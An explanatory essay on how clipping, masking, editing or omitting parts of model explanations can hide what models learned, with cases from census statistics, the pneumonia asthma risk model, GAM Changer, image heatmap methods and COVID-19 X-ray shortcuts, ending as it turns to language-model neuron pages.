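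The order puts accuracy first, and the Bureau says noise had made users trust its statistics less. The Bureau also concedes that the new methods can reduce the detail available for small areas and small groups. In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026), a computer scientist who pioneered differential privacy, is much more critical. Dwork says the Bureau had planned to use the method again in 2030, and expects the order to produce less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. Grouped figures can still reveal confidential information. If a table gives the combined staff of a town's only brewery and its only bottling company, anyone who knows the size of one can subtract it to find the size of the other.

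Hart also reports an argument that users can see coarsening and withheld figures more easily than noise. They can tell that a blank cell or an entry such as "10 to 19" leaves something out, whereas a count of 3 in the 2020 tables looks exact. But the noise was hard to see largely because post-processing had removed the negative and fractional counts. JASON had pointed out in 2022 that printing those counts would show users at once that the figures were not exact.

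Coarsening can also introduce bias. If 1,000 blocks each have 3 members of a group and the Bureau rounds to the nearest 10, every block shows 0 and the sum is 3,000 too low. Random rounding would show 10 in about 30% of the blocks and 0 in the rest, so the sum would be about right. The Bureau still allows random rounding for some products, but Hart reports that the Bureau has ruled it out for the 2030 census.

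## A risk model that rated asthma patients as safer

A medical prediction can look as wrong as a block with −3 residents and still be accurate. In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One program learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than the rest, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. The researchers noticed this only because that program's rules were readable. They then decided not to use their most accurate program on patients, because they couldn't read what it had learned.

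### The patients and the models

The project wanted to help doctors decide whether to treat a pneumonia patient in hospital or at home. The group wanted a model that would very rarely recommend home treatment for someone who belonged in hospital, according to *The use of misclassification costs to learn rule based decision support models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995). *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, fitting each to data from 9,847 patients and testing it on another 4,352.

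In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) applied newer methods to data from the same patients. Of the 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.9%) had died. Each patient's record contained 46 features, such as age, asthma, heart rate, blood tests and X-ray findings. The table gives each model's AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

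| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (one weight per feature) | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model (one curve per feature) | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs of features | 0.858 |

In the 1990s, neural networks had predicted risk more accurately than logistic regression. Their AUC was about 0.02 higher on these patients, and 0.86 compared with 0.77 on another set. The team still chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it.

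### Why the pattern was accurate

Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that when he asked the project's doctors about the rule, they said it was probably a true pattern. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals probably admitted most of them at once, some directly to intensive care. This prompt care worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

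The rule was therefore a correct estimate, but it was unsafe to act on. A hospital that used it to send asthma patients home would take away the care that had kept them alive. Testing couldn't reveal this danger because the asthma patients in the test data had received the same prompt care, so a model scored better if it rated them as low-risk.

The project estimated the risk of death under existing treatment, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk without admission. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* makes the same point about deciding whether to start any treatment. Other users need the risk under existing treatment. Caruana notes that an insurer setting premiums would make better financial decisions with the asthma pattern left in.

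The explanation rests on the doctors' judgement, and care may not be the only cause of the lower risk. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied people with severe sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Those with stable asthma had 43% lower odds of dying in intensive care than those without asthma, while those having an asthma attack had four times the odds. All the patients were in intensive care, so admission alone can't explain the difference, although earlier admission might. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality* found that among people with COVID-19 in Spain, those with asthma had 22% lower odds of death. Even if asthma itself gives some protection, the pneumonia data can't show whether asthma patients would be safe at home.

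### How an additive model makes the pattern visible

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and each extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. A doctor reads the age curve to see how age affects the model's prediction. In the pneumonia model, the curve stays near −0.27 up to age 50, reaches zero at about 70 and climbs to +0.35 at 86. Asthma is either present or absent, so it has only two values, and the value for patients with asthma was lower.

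Caruana and colleagues also found patterns in the curves that they hadn't been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk too, and the researchers suspect that earlier and more aggressive care was again the reason. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and when they checked, no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The records apparently used 0 for any rate that was normal or unmeasured, which was the case for 91% of patients.

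A neural network combines its inputs through many layers of weights, so no single number shows how asthma affects its predictions. A researcher could switch the asthma entry on and off and compare the predictions, but would think to do so only after suspecting asthma. Because a weaker, rule-learning program had learned the asthma pattern, the 1990s team assumed that the network had too. They worried more about patterns they didn't know to look for, and later findings on chest pain and lung disease, which the rule-learning program had missed, suggest they were right to worry. Image models raise the same problem, and heatmaps have exposed shortcuts in models that read X-rays.

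### Three ways to handle the asthma term

Suppose a model's baseline log-odds of death are −2.20, a 10% risk, and asthma contributes −0.75. An asthma patient who is otherwise average then scores −2.95, a 5% risk. The hospital treats patients at home if their predicted risk is below 8%. Suppose also that 25% of asthma patients would die if treated at home. Nobody can learn this from the data, because hospitals admitted every asthma patient in it.

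| Response | Predicted risk with asthma | Result of the 8% rule | What a clinician can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the asthma term out of the display | 5% | Treated at home | Nothing about asthma |
| Set the term to zero in the model | 10% | Admitted | That asthma makes no difference, which is false |
| Keep the term and explain it | 5% | Treated at home, unless a doctor overrides the rule | That asthma patients do well with prompt hospital care, and that their risk at home is unknown |

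Leaving the asthma term out of the display is the worst choice. The patient still goes home, and the doctor no longer has the clue that could have prevented it. A careful doctor might notice that the displayed terms add up to 10% while the total is 5%, but only if the screen lists every other term. An operator can also leave the asthma term out by accident. In a second model, for hospital readmissions, Caruana and colleagues had space to show only the six terms that raised each patient's risk most, so a term that lowers risk would never appear.

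Setting the asthma term to zero protects patients but makes the estimate worse. If 1,000 asthma patients receive the usual care, the edited model predicts 100 deaths, but only 50 occur. Caruana and colleagues also suggest giving asthma a positive value. For admission decisions, the right value in this example would be +1.10, but the operator would have to guess it.

Doctors learn the most from an explanation, but it has no effect when a computer applies the 8% rule, and a hurried doctor may not read it. The operator can combine the last two responses by using the edited model for admissions and displaying the original −0.75 next to it, with the reason for the edit.

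### Deleting the variable can bring the pattern back

An operator might prefer to delete asthma from the data and refit the model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and 80 of those 100 wheeze. Of the other 900, 45 wheeze. Wheezing itself doesn't affect the risk, which is 5% for patients with asthma and 10% for those without it.

Without the asthma variable, the model treats all 125 wheezing patients as one group. On average, 8.5 of them die (4 with asthma and 4.5 without), so the model gives wheezing patients a risk of 6.8%.

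| | Asthma, wheezing | Asthma, no wheezing | No asthma, wheezing | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Asthma term set to zero after fitting | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Asthma deleted before fitting | 6.8% | 9.9% | 6.8% | 9.9% |

Under the 8% rule, the refitted model sends home 80 of the 100 asthma patients, and about 20 of them die instead of 4. It also sends home 45 wheezing patients without asthma, whom the original model would have admitted. Because asthma no longer appears in the model, an overseer has little reason to suspect it.

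For this reason, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) advises operators to keep troublesome features during training and edit them afterwards. Deleting them first hides the problem and makes it harder to correct. Editing can also fail, because a model trained on both asthma and wheezing may split the effect between them, and changing only the asthma term would then leave part of the effect in place.

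### What physicians changed with GAM Changer

Wang, Kale and colleagues, including Caruana and two physicians, built GAM Changer, a program for editing an additive model's curves on screen (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022). They tried it on the pneumonia data, where a machine-learning researcher discussed the edits with a physician and then set asthma's contribution to zero.

The physicians also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had dropped to the level of people about 30 years younger. The drop may have been noise from a very small group, or people who live that long may be unusually robust. Without good evidence for the second explanation, the physicians didn't want to deprive very old patients of care. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the program. It wrongly moved two survivors into the high-risk group, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The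 program also showed that the edit disproportionately affected women, who live longer on average.

A physician then edited a model of sepsis in children that the team had fitted to data on 26,564 patients. The predicted risk dipped slightly for temperatures of 103–104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician flattened the dip so that doctors wouldn't underestimate these children's risk. The physician also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though the lowest readings were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues say they would edit differently for prostate cancer screening, where false alarms are the greater danger.

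These edits deliberately made the models less faithful to the data, so the record of them matters. GAM Changer saves every edit as a separate version of the model, with a time, an identifier and a message in which the editor can give reasons. Editors can return to any earlier version, and they must review and confirm all their changes before saving the model and its history. An auditor with the file can therefore recover the original asthma term, but a doctor treating a patient can see it only if the hospital displays it.

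The evaluation measured usability and did not measure effects on patients. Seven data scientists, all experienced with additive models, spent about an hour each editing a loan model. They rated the program 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it full marks for enjoyment. For the medical models, the team checked accuracy on patients from the training data, but overall accuracy barely changes when an edit affects only a few people. Wang and colleagues planned to study the edited sepsis model in a large hospital. Until such a study is done, the case for these edits depends on the physicians' judgement.

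### Forcing a feature to act in one direction

Some of the data scientists already removed strange patterns in their jobs. Two of them had to, because lenders must explain adverse decisions to applicants, and an explanation based on a strange pattern may make no sense to the applicant.

In the loan model, the predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debt went from 0% to 3% of income, levelled off, and fell once debt passed 8%. Five of the seven thought the initial rise made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience of repaying loans. Two of those five flattened it anyway, though neither claimed that the pattern was false. One wanted the relationship to run in a single direction, and the other didn't want to punish people for having no debt.

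Lenders can build this preference into a model with a *monotonicity constraint*, which forces a feature to act in one direction only. A model f is increasing in a feature x if

f(x, z) ≤ f(x′, z) whenever x ≤ x′,

where z stands for all the other features. *Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) treats such constraints as a fairness requirement in credit scoring. For example, an applicant who has missed three payments should never get a better score than an otherwise identical applicant who has missed two.

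An operator can also impose the rule after fitting. GAM Changer does this by finding the closest curve that never goes down. If four age groups of equal size have scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6, it replaces the middle two with their average, giving 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. This removes a dip that may be noise. One of the data scientists said that enforcing monotonicity and removing small bumps had made models more accurate in use.

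A constraint can go wrong in the asthma case because the pattern in the data was real. Suppose the operator in the wheezing example requires, during fitting, that asthma never lowers the predicted risk. The best-fitting asthma term is then zero, and the wheezing term picks up the effect exactly as if the operator had deleted the asthma variable. The asthma term looks harmless, but the hospital still sends most asthma patients home.

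A constraint on a single curve can also move a pattern into the terms for pairs of features. Caruana compares this to writing 10x as 100x − 90x, which changes the parts but not the total. In the pneumonia model, smoothing the age curve seemed to remove the drop after age 100, but that detail may have moved into the pair terms. The formal definition of monotonicity avoids this problem because it applies to the whole prediction, so an overseer should check the whole prediction too.

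### Accurate models that harm patients

A model whose harmful predictions come true can seem to improve once doctors use it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* describes a hospital that offers radiotherapy only to the cancer patients it expects to live longest. The hospital therefore stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, although these tumours respond better to it than slow-growing ones.

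Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without treatment. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive with treatment and 20% without it. If the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are further apart. An overseer who monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model had improved.

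By contrast, the asthma model's accuracy would fall if a hospital sent home asthma patients with a predicted risk of 5% and 25% of them died. Monitoring would reveal the error only after these deaths. Accuracy can also fall because a model has helped patients. If doctors use it to find high-risk patients and then save them, its predictions of death will look wrong.

Calibration doesn't rule out harm to asthma patients either. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains that acting on a calibrated model is, on average, no worse than treating everyone or treating no one, but that it can still harm particular subgroups.

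Some models are accurate because they pick up what clinicians have already noticed. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early version of a widely studied sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital record software. Its AUC was 0.62 on all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers excluded predictions made after clinicians showed signs of planning treatment. An updated version did only slightly worse in a similar test, so operators need to check each model separately. If the operator left doctors' test orders out of a list of risk factors, an overseer couldn't see that an alert was based on what doctors already suspected.

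More data of the same kind won't fix this. *From algorithms to action* argues that larger datasets and more flexible algorithms can't close the gap between accuracy and usefulness, because it is a problem of cause and effect. One remedy is *prediction under intervention*, which estimates a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. According to *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, researchers should ideally train such models on data from randomised trials, though they can use ordinary records if they adjust properly for differences between treated and untreated patients. But if hospitals admitted virtually every asthma patient with pneumonia, the records include almost no such patients who were sent home for comparison, and Caruana points out that it would be unethical to send some home to see what happens.

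Hospitals can more safely test a model's effect by randomly choosing which doctors have access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes. Some areas still lack such tests. *Risk prediction models for enteral feeding intolerance in critically ill patients*, a review of models that predict which patients will tolerate tube feeding poorly, found acceptable to excellent accuracy but no study that formally tested whether acting on the predictions helped patients. A trial could reveal a dangerous rule only after it had affected some patients, so doctors should read the model's terms before the trial begins.

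## Negative and odd attributions in image heatmaps

Unlike the program that revealed the asthma pattern, an image classifier has no readable rules, and its inputs are thousands of pixels. People often inspect it with a *heatmap*, which colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the model's score for a class such as "cat". Each colour represents a number called an *attribution*, which is positive if that part of the image raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Before anyone sees the heatmap, software often sets negative attributions to zero, drops their signs, caps the largest values or averages several maps. Heatmaps also highlight places that seem irrelevant, such as the corner of an X-ray, and an operator may want to hide those too.

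### From attributions to colours

A linear model computes a score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the products. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues note in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that each product is a sensible measure of what the input contributed to the score. The table shows a made-up model that scores a photo for "cat" using one number from each of four regions.

| Region | Input | Weight | Attribution | Negatives set to zero | Absolute value | Absolute value, capped at 4 |
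|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat's face | 2 | +4 | +8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Dog's face | 2 | −3 | −6 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Sofa | 1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wall | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The attributions add up to the score of 3. Setting the negative ones to zero makes the dog look as irrelevant as the wall, so a viewer can't tell why a photo with such a clear cat scored only 3. Taking absolute values makes the dog look like the second-best evidence for a cat, and after capping, it looks as important as the cat.

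Deep networks aren't linear, so software has to approximate the contributions. Most methods start from the *gradient*, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. In a linear model, the gradient is the weight. Integrated Gradients, a common method, compares the image with a *baseline* image. It multiplies each pixel's difference from the baseline by the pixel's average gradient as the baseline gradually changes into the image.

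The choice of baseline can change the signs. The table uses a baseline of 0 for every region. With a baseline of 1, the four attributions become +4, −3, 0 and −2, so the wall counts against "cat". Both versions are correct, because each measures the effect of a region relative to a different baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites work in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign for most features. An operator who clips negative values therefore hides different regions depending on a setting that the viewer may not know about.

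### Grad-CAM's rule against negative values

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works with *feature maps*. These are grids inside the network that record where it found a particular pattern, such as fur. Grad-CAM gives each feature map Aᵏ a weight αₖ, the average gradient of the class score with respect to the map's values. It then computes

heatmap = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + …)

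where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Suppose there are two feature maps with weights of +2 and −1. A place where their values are 3 and 1 gets 5. A place where they are 1 and 5 gets −3, which the heatmap displays as 0, exactly like a place where the network found nothing.

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show where in an image the network detects an object, and they reason that negative pixels probably belong to other classes. They report that without clipping, the maps sometimes highlight more than the chosen class and are worse at locating it. *Grad-CAM++* (2017) describes a later variant that keeps only the positive gradients when computing the weights, and reports that a version using all the gradients performed worse than the original Grad-CAM on 2,510 images. So clipping helps viewers locate an object, but it doesn't help them learn what nearly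 stopped the network from recognising it.

The Grad-CAM paper also describes how to map the regions that count against a class, by reversing the sign of the gradients and running the method again. This second map contains what the first one discarded, so subtracting it from the first restores the signed values, provided the software hasn't rescaled the two maps separately. Guided backpropagation, another popular method, has no such remedy because it discards negative gradients at every ReLU step as it works back from the score to the pixels, so they never reach the final map.

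Clipped maps can still expose serious faults. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on pictures from an image search to tell doctors from nurses. Grad-CAM showed that the network was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on test images rose from 82% to 90%. Grad-CAM could show this fault because the hairstyles counted in favour of the predicted class. If the hairstyles had only counted against that class, the map would have left them blank.

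### Absolute values, caps and averages

Smilkov and colleagues discuss three other steps that make heatmaps easier to read. The first is to display the absolute value of each gradient. They do this because the sign of a gradient depends on the background. Brightening a dark ball on a white background makes it harder to see, so its pixels have negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. Either sign is equally good evidence of a ball. On ordinary photographs, absolute values gave clearer heatmaps. In the standard dataset of handwritten digits, the digits are always white, so a positive gradient does indicate evidence for the class.

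This is a good reason to drop the sign of a raw gradient, which shows how brightening a pixel would change the score. It is not a good reason to drop the sign of an attribution, because that shows whether the region raised or lowered the score. In the cat example, dropping the attribution's sign makes evidence against a cat look like evidence for one.

The second step is to cap the largest values:

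displayed value = the smaller of |M| and the 99th percentile of |M|

where M is the pixel's value in the map. A few pixels often have much higher gradients than the rest, and without a cap the map may look almost entirely black. But in an image of 300 by 300 pixels, the top 1% is 900 pixels, and they all end up equally bright. That is enough for a printed label 30 pixels wide and 30 high. A viewer would see that the label mattered but not that it mattered, say, 50 times as much as anything else.

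The third step is SmoothGrad itself. It adds random noise to n copies of the image x, makes a map M for each and averages them:

smoothed map = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)]

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range usually worked well and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They introduced the averaging because a pixel's gradient can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person, and they suspect that most of these changes are meaningless. But they acknowledge that the speckles in a raw map might accurately reflect how the network makes its decision. If a pixel's gradient is +3 in half the copies and −3 in the other half, the average is 0, so the pixel looks irrelevant even though the score is very sensitive to it.

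Smoothing has some theoretical support. Sarpong and Commey describe a result by Yeh and colleagues that, under certain conditions, smoothing makes a map more stable without making it worse at predicting how the score responds to changes in the image. But *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites an analysis in which Seo and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad does not really smooth the gradient. An operator therefore can't assume that a smoothed map is the original with the noise removed.

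Some recent tools keep positive and negative attributions separate. *LAYER* (2025), which looks for the tissue layers involved in low back pain, calculates a positive and a negative score for each layer. It then tests whether higher positive scores go with higher odds of pain and higher negative scores with lower odds. This check on the explanations would be impossible if the software had already removed the signs.

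### Inputs that only cancel noise

A correct heatmap can highlight a region that has nothing to do with what the model predicts. Suppose a disease adds 10 units of brightness to a patch of an X-ray over the lung, and haze from the machine adds 10 units everywhere. Each occurs in half the pictures, independently of the other. A second patch, outside the body, shows only the haze.

| Disease signal | Haze | Lung patch | Outside patch | Lung patch minus outside patch |
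|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The outside patch averages 5 whether or not the patient is ill, so it is useless for diagnosis on its own. But a lung patch of 10 could mean either disease or haze, and only the outside patch can distinguish the two. The best model gives the lung patch a weight of +1 and the outside patch a weight of −1, by the same arithmetic that gives some forecasters negative weights.

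For a healthy patient with a hazy picture, the attributions are +10 and −10, and the score is 0. If the software clips the negative value, the heatmap shows a bright patch on a healthy lung with nothing to offset it. The full heatmap has an odd mark outside the body, but it correctly shows why the score is 0.

Statisticians call an input like the outside patch a *suppressor variable*. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), which builds on work by Haufe and colleagues from 2014, argues that highlighting suppressors is misleading because people assume that a highlighted input is related to the target. For example, if the haze were twice as strong over the lung as outside the body, the outside patch would need a weight of −2, and a reader might think it twice as important as the lung. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor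 variables* (2021) proposes that methods should highlight only inputs with a statistical relationship to the target. Several methods failed this standard in its simulations, though the paper says it is hard to estimate how often suppressors distort explanations in practice. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor can have no effect on the target in the real world, just as removing the haze from an X-ray doesn't make the patient healthier.

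The opposing view is that a heatmap should describe the model rather than the disease. Sarpong and Commey define *faithfulness* as whether an attribution reflects what the model does, as distinct from plausibility, which is whether it matches what people would mark as evidence. A faithful heatmap therefore has to show the outside patch, because raising the patch's brightness by 10 units lowers the score by 10.

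The right view depends on what the reader wants to know. A researcher studying where the disease appears should not be looking at the outside patch, but an overseer who has to predict when the model will fail needs to know about it. If a technician crops the picture and software fills the gap with black, the model will give every healthy patient with a hazy picture a score of 10. The overseer could not predict this from a heatmap that leaves out the suppressor.

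An operator could supply both kinds of map. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) describes PatternLocal, which approximates the model near one image with a linear one, then converts the linear model's weights to reduce the influence of suppressors. In a linear case like the haze example, the conversion measures how each input varies with the model's output, so weights of +1 and −1 become 1 and 0. PatternLocal reduced false highlights on a benchmark of non-linear tasks. A patch that appears in the ordinary map but not in the converted one is probably a suppressor. If a patch appears in both, it is related to the model's output, and the overseer should ask why.

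### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

Heatmap methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. People may then choose the method whose heatmaps look most sensible. Experiments since 2018 show why this is risky.

A short paper by researchers at Google, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that networks with random weights produced explanations similar to those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, responded that the explanations looked similar because the analysis had ignored the signs of the attributions and, for Integrated Gradients, had included pixels whose attributions are always zero. With both corrected, the maps from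 random and trained networks were uncorrelated. Sundararajan and Taly had helped create Integrated Gradients, so they had a stake in the answer, but a fuller study by Adebayo's group supported them on the signs.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back to the image. This destroys what the network has learned, so a method that describes the network should then give very different maps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. They also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

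The Integrated Gradients map of a bird still looked like a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation between its absolute values and those of the original map stayed high. But the correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

A small example shows how this can happen. Take four pixels of a white digit on a black background, with brightnesses 0, 0, 1 and 1, and multiply each by its gradient:

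| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Attribution, trained network | 0 | 0 | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.7 | +0.5 |
| Attribution, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The black background always gets zero attribution, so both maps outline the digit. Their absolute values are almost the same, but every sign has reversed. Showing only absolute values therefore hides the clearest evidence that someone has replaced the trained network with a useless one.

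Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Integrated Gradients still outlined the digits. The researchers thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned how much the tests prove. They noted that if a picture contains only a digit, even a random network may respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps from trained and random networks don't show that a method is bad. They built tasks without this problem. In one, each picture paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with something from another, such as a baboon, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Guided backpropagation passed this test because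 it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves of the picture for an untrained one. Plain gradients also passed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, identified two further problems with these checks. A method that produces random noise gets an excellent score, because its maps never resemble each other. Also, if the lower layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image with blurred copies and measured how the network responded. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain gradients on this test.

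Similarity measures can also be misleading for maps without negative values. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.963 between a model's own explanation maps before and after randomisation, where 1 means that the maps are identical apart from their overall brightness. But the top tenths of the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. This happens because any two fairly even maps with only positive values have a high cosine similarity. For example, a map with values 10, 11 and 12 and a map with values 12, 11 and 10 rank the regions in opposite orders, but their cosine similarity is 0.99. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the maps from two other methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, kept similar shapes after randomisation because these methods divide the image into patches before running the model.

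The tests are therefore a poor way to rank methods, but they show that a heatmap can look right for reasons unrelated to the model. An overseer who accepts a map because it outlines the bird may be accepting a copy of the outline in the image, which doesn't show what the model relied on.

### Highlights outside the lungs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such models to find out what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; journal version 2021). They used 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, mostly from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 X-rays of other patients from one US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would let a model guess the diagnosis without using signs of disease.

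The models did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. To see why, the team made heatmaps with a variant of Integrated Gradients. Some heatmaps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters marking the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, or the image's edges. In one COVID-19 patient's X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners. In another, the only highlight was on the diaphragm, the muscle below the lungs.

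To check whether these highlights were noise, DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative image. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, so the new marker alone multiplied the negative patient's predicted odds by about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size rarely had as large an effect. In another X-ray, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

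The odd highlights were therefore accurate, and they pointed to faults that testing at a new hospital could miss. Patients were also positioned differently in positive and negative images in the Spanish data, so a model that relied on positioning would keep some of its apparent accuracy there. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. The harm to patients was probably small, because clinical use of these models was "rare or nonexistent", according to DeGrave in an interview with the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021).

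### What a lung mask would have hidden

An operator could easily justify showing heatmaps only inside the lungs, because radiologists look for COVID-19 there and a highlighted side marker, such as the letter "R", looks like a software error. Suppose 60% of a model's attribution falls on the side marker, 25% on the corners and 15% in the lungs. If the operator masks everything outside the lungs and rescales the colours, the remaining 15% fills the whole colour range. The radiologist then sees a vivid heatmap where they would expect one, with no sign that 85% of the attribution was elsewhere.

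The heatmaps that DeGrave and colleagues published would have been especially easy to distort in this way, because they coloured pixels by percentile. If software recalculates the percentiles inside the mask, some part of the lungs always gets the brightest colour, however little it contributed. Without rescaling, the X-ray with highlights only on the diaphragm would have appeared blank, which might have led someone to ask why. Another of their examples, which had highlights on both the lungs and a side marker, would have looked like a sound diagnosis after masking.

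Clipping negative values could have hidden the markers too. If a marker from the US hospital lowers the COVID-19 score, it has a negative attribution, and a Grad-CAM map for "COVID-19" would not highlight it. An overseer reviewing healthy patients' X-rays would then miss the marker that led the model to classify them as healthy.

Masking the X-ray itself stops the model from using the markers or corners, which can remove some shortcuts but perhaps not all of them. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to isolate the lungs and another to classify them. The heatmaps agreed with areas that radiologists had marked as important, but the researchers still found signs of bias from the way the data had been collected. A plausible heatmap is therefore weak evidence of a sound model, even when the model is given only the lungs.

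A masked display may still suit a radiologist who only wants to know which part of the lung to examine. But the people who check the model need the whole map for many patients. As Janizek told the Allen School, a model can seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and problems become clear only across many. The operator could also print the share of total absolute attribution that falls outside the lungs next to each masked heatmap, which would be 85% in the example above.

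## What language-model inspection tools and reasoning summaries leave out

Researchers who want to know how a language model reached an answer read pages that each describe one of its internal parts, and diagrams that connect those parts. Both show only a small selection of the numbers inside the model. People who only use the model may also see a selection, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer and the operator often displays a summary instead of the full text.

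### What a page about one neuron shows

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every neuron in the model's MLP layers (the blocks that hold its neurons) computes one number, its *activation*. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the neuron then multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the information that later layers receive. An activation of +3 adds 3w, while an activation of −3 adds −3w, which has the opposite effect.

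A page about a neuron usually shows a label, the texts that activate the neuron most, and the words it makes more likely. Another language model often writes the label after reading those texts. The table shows an invented example.

| Text | Activation at the last word |
|---|---|
| The bank raised its interest rate | +9 |
| We fixed our mortgage rate | +8 |
| Savers want a better rate | +8 |
| The nurse checked his heart rate | +3 |
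| The country has a low birth rate | +2 |
| The cat slept on the sofa | 0 |
| Members pay a flat fee | −6 |
| The garage made a one-off charge | −7 |

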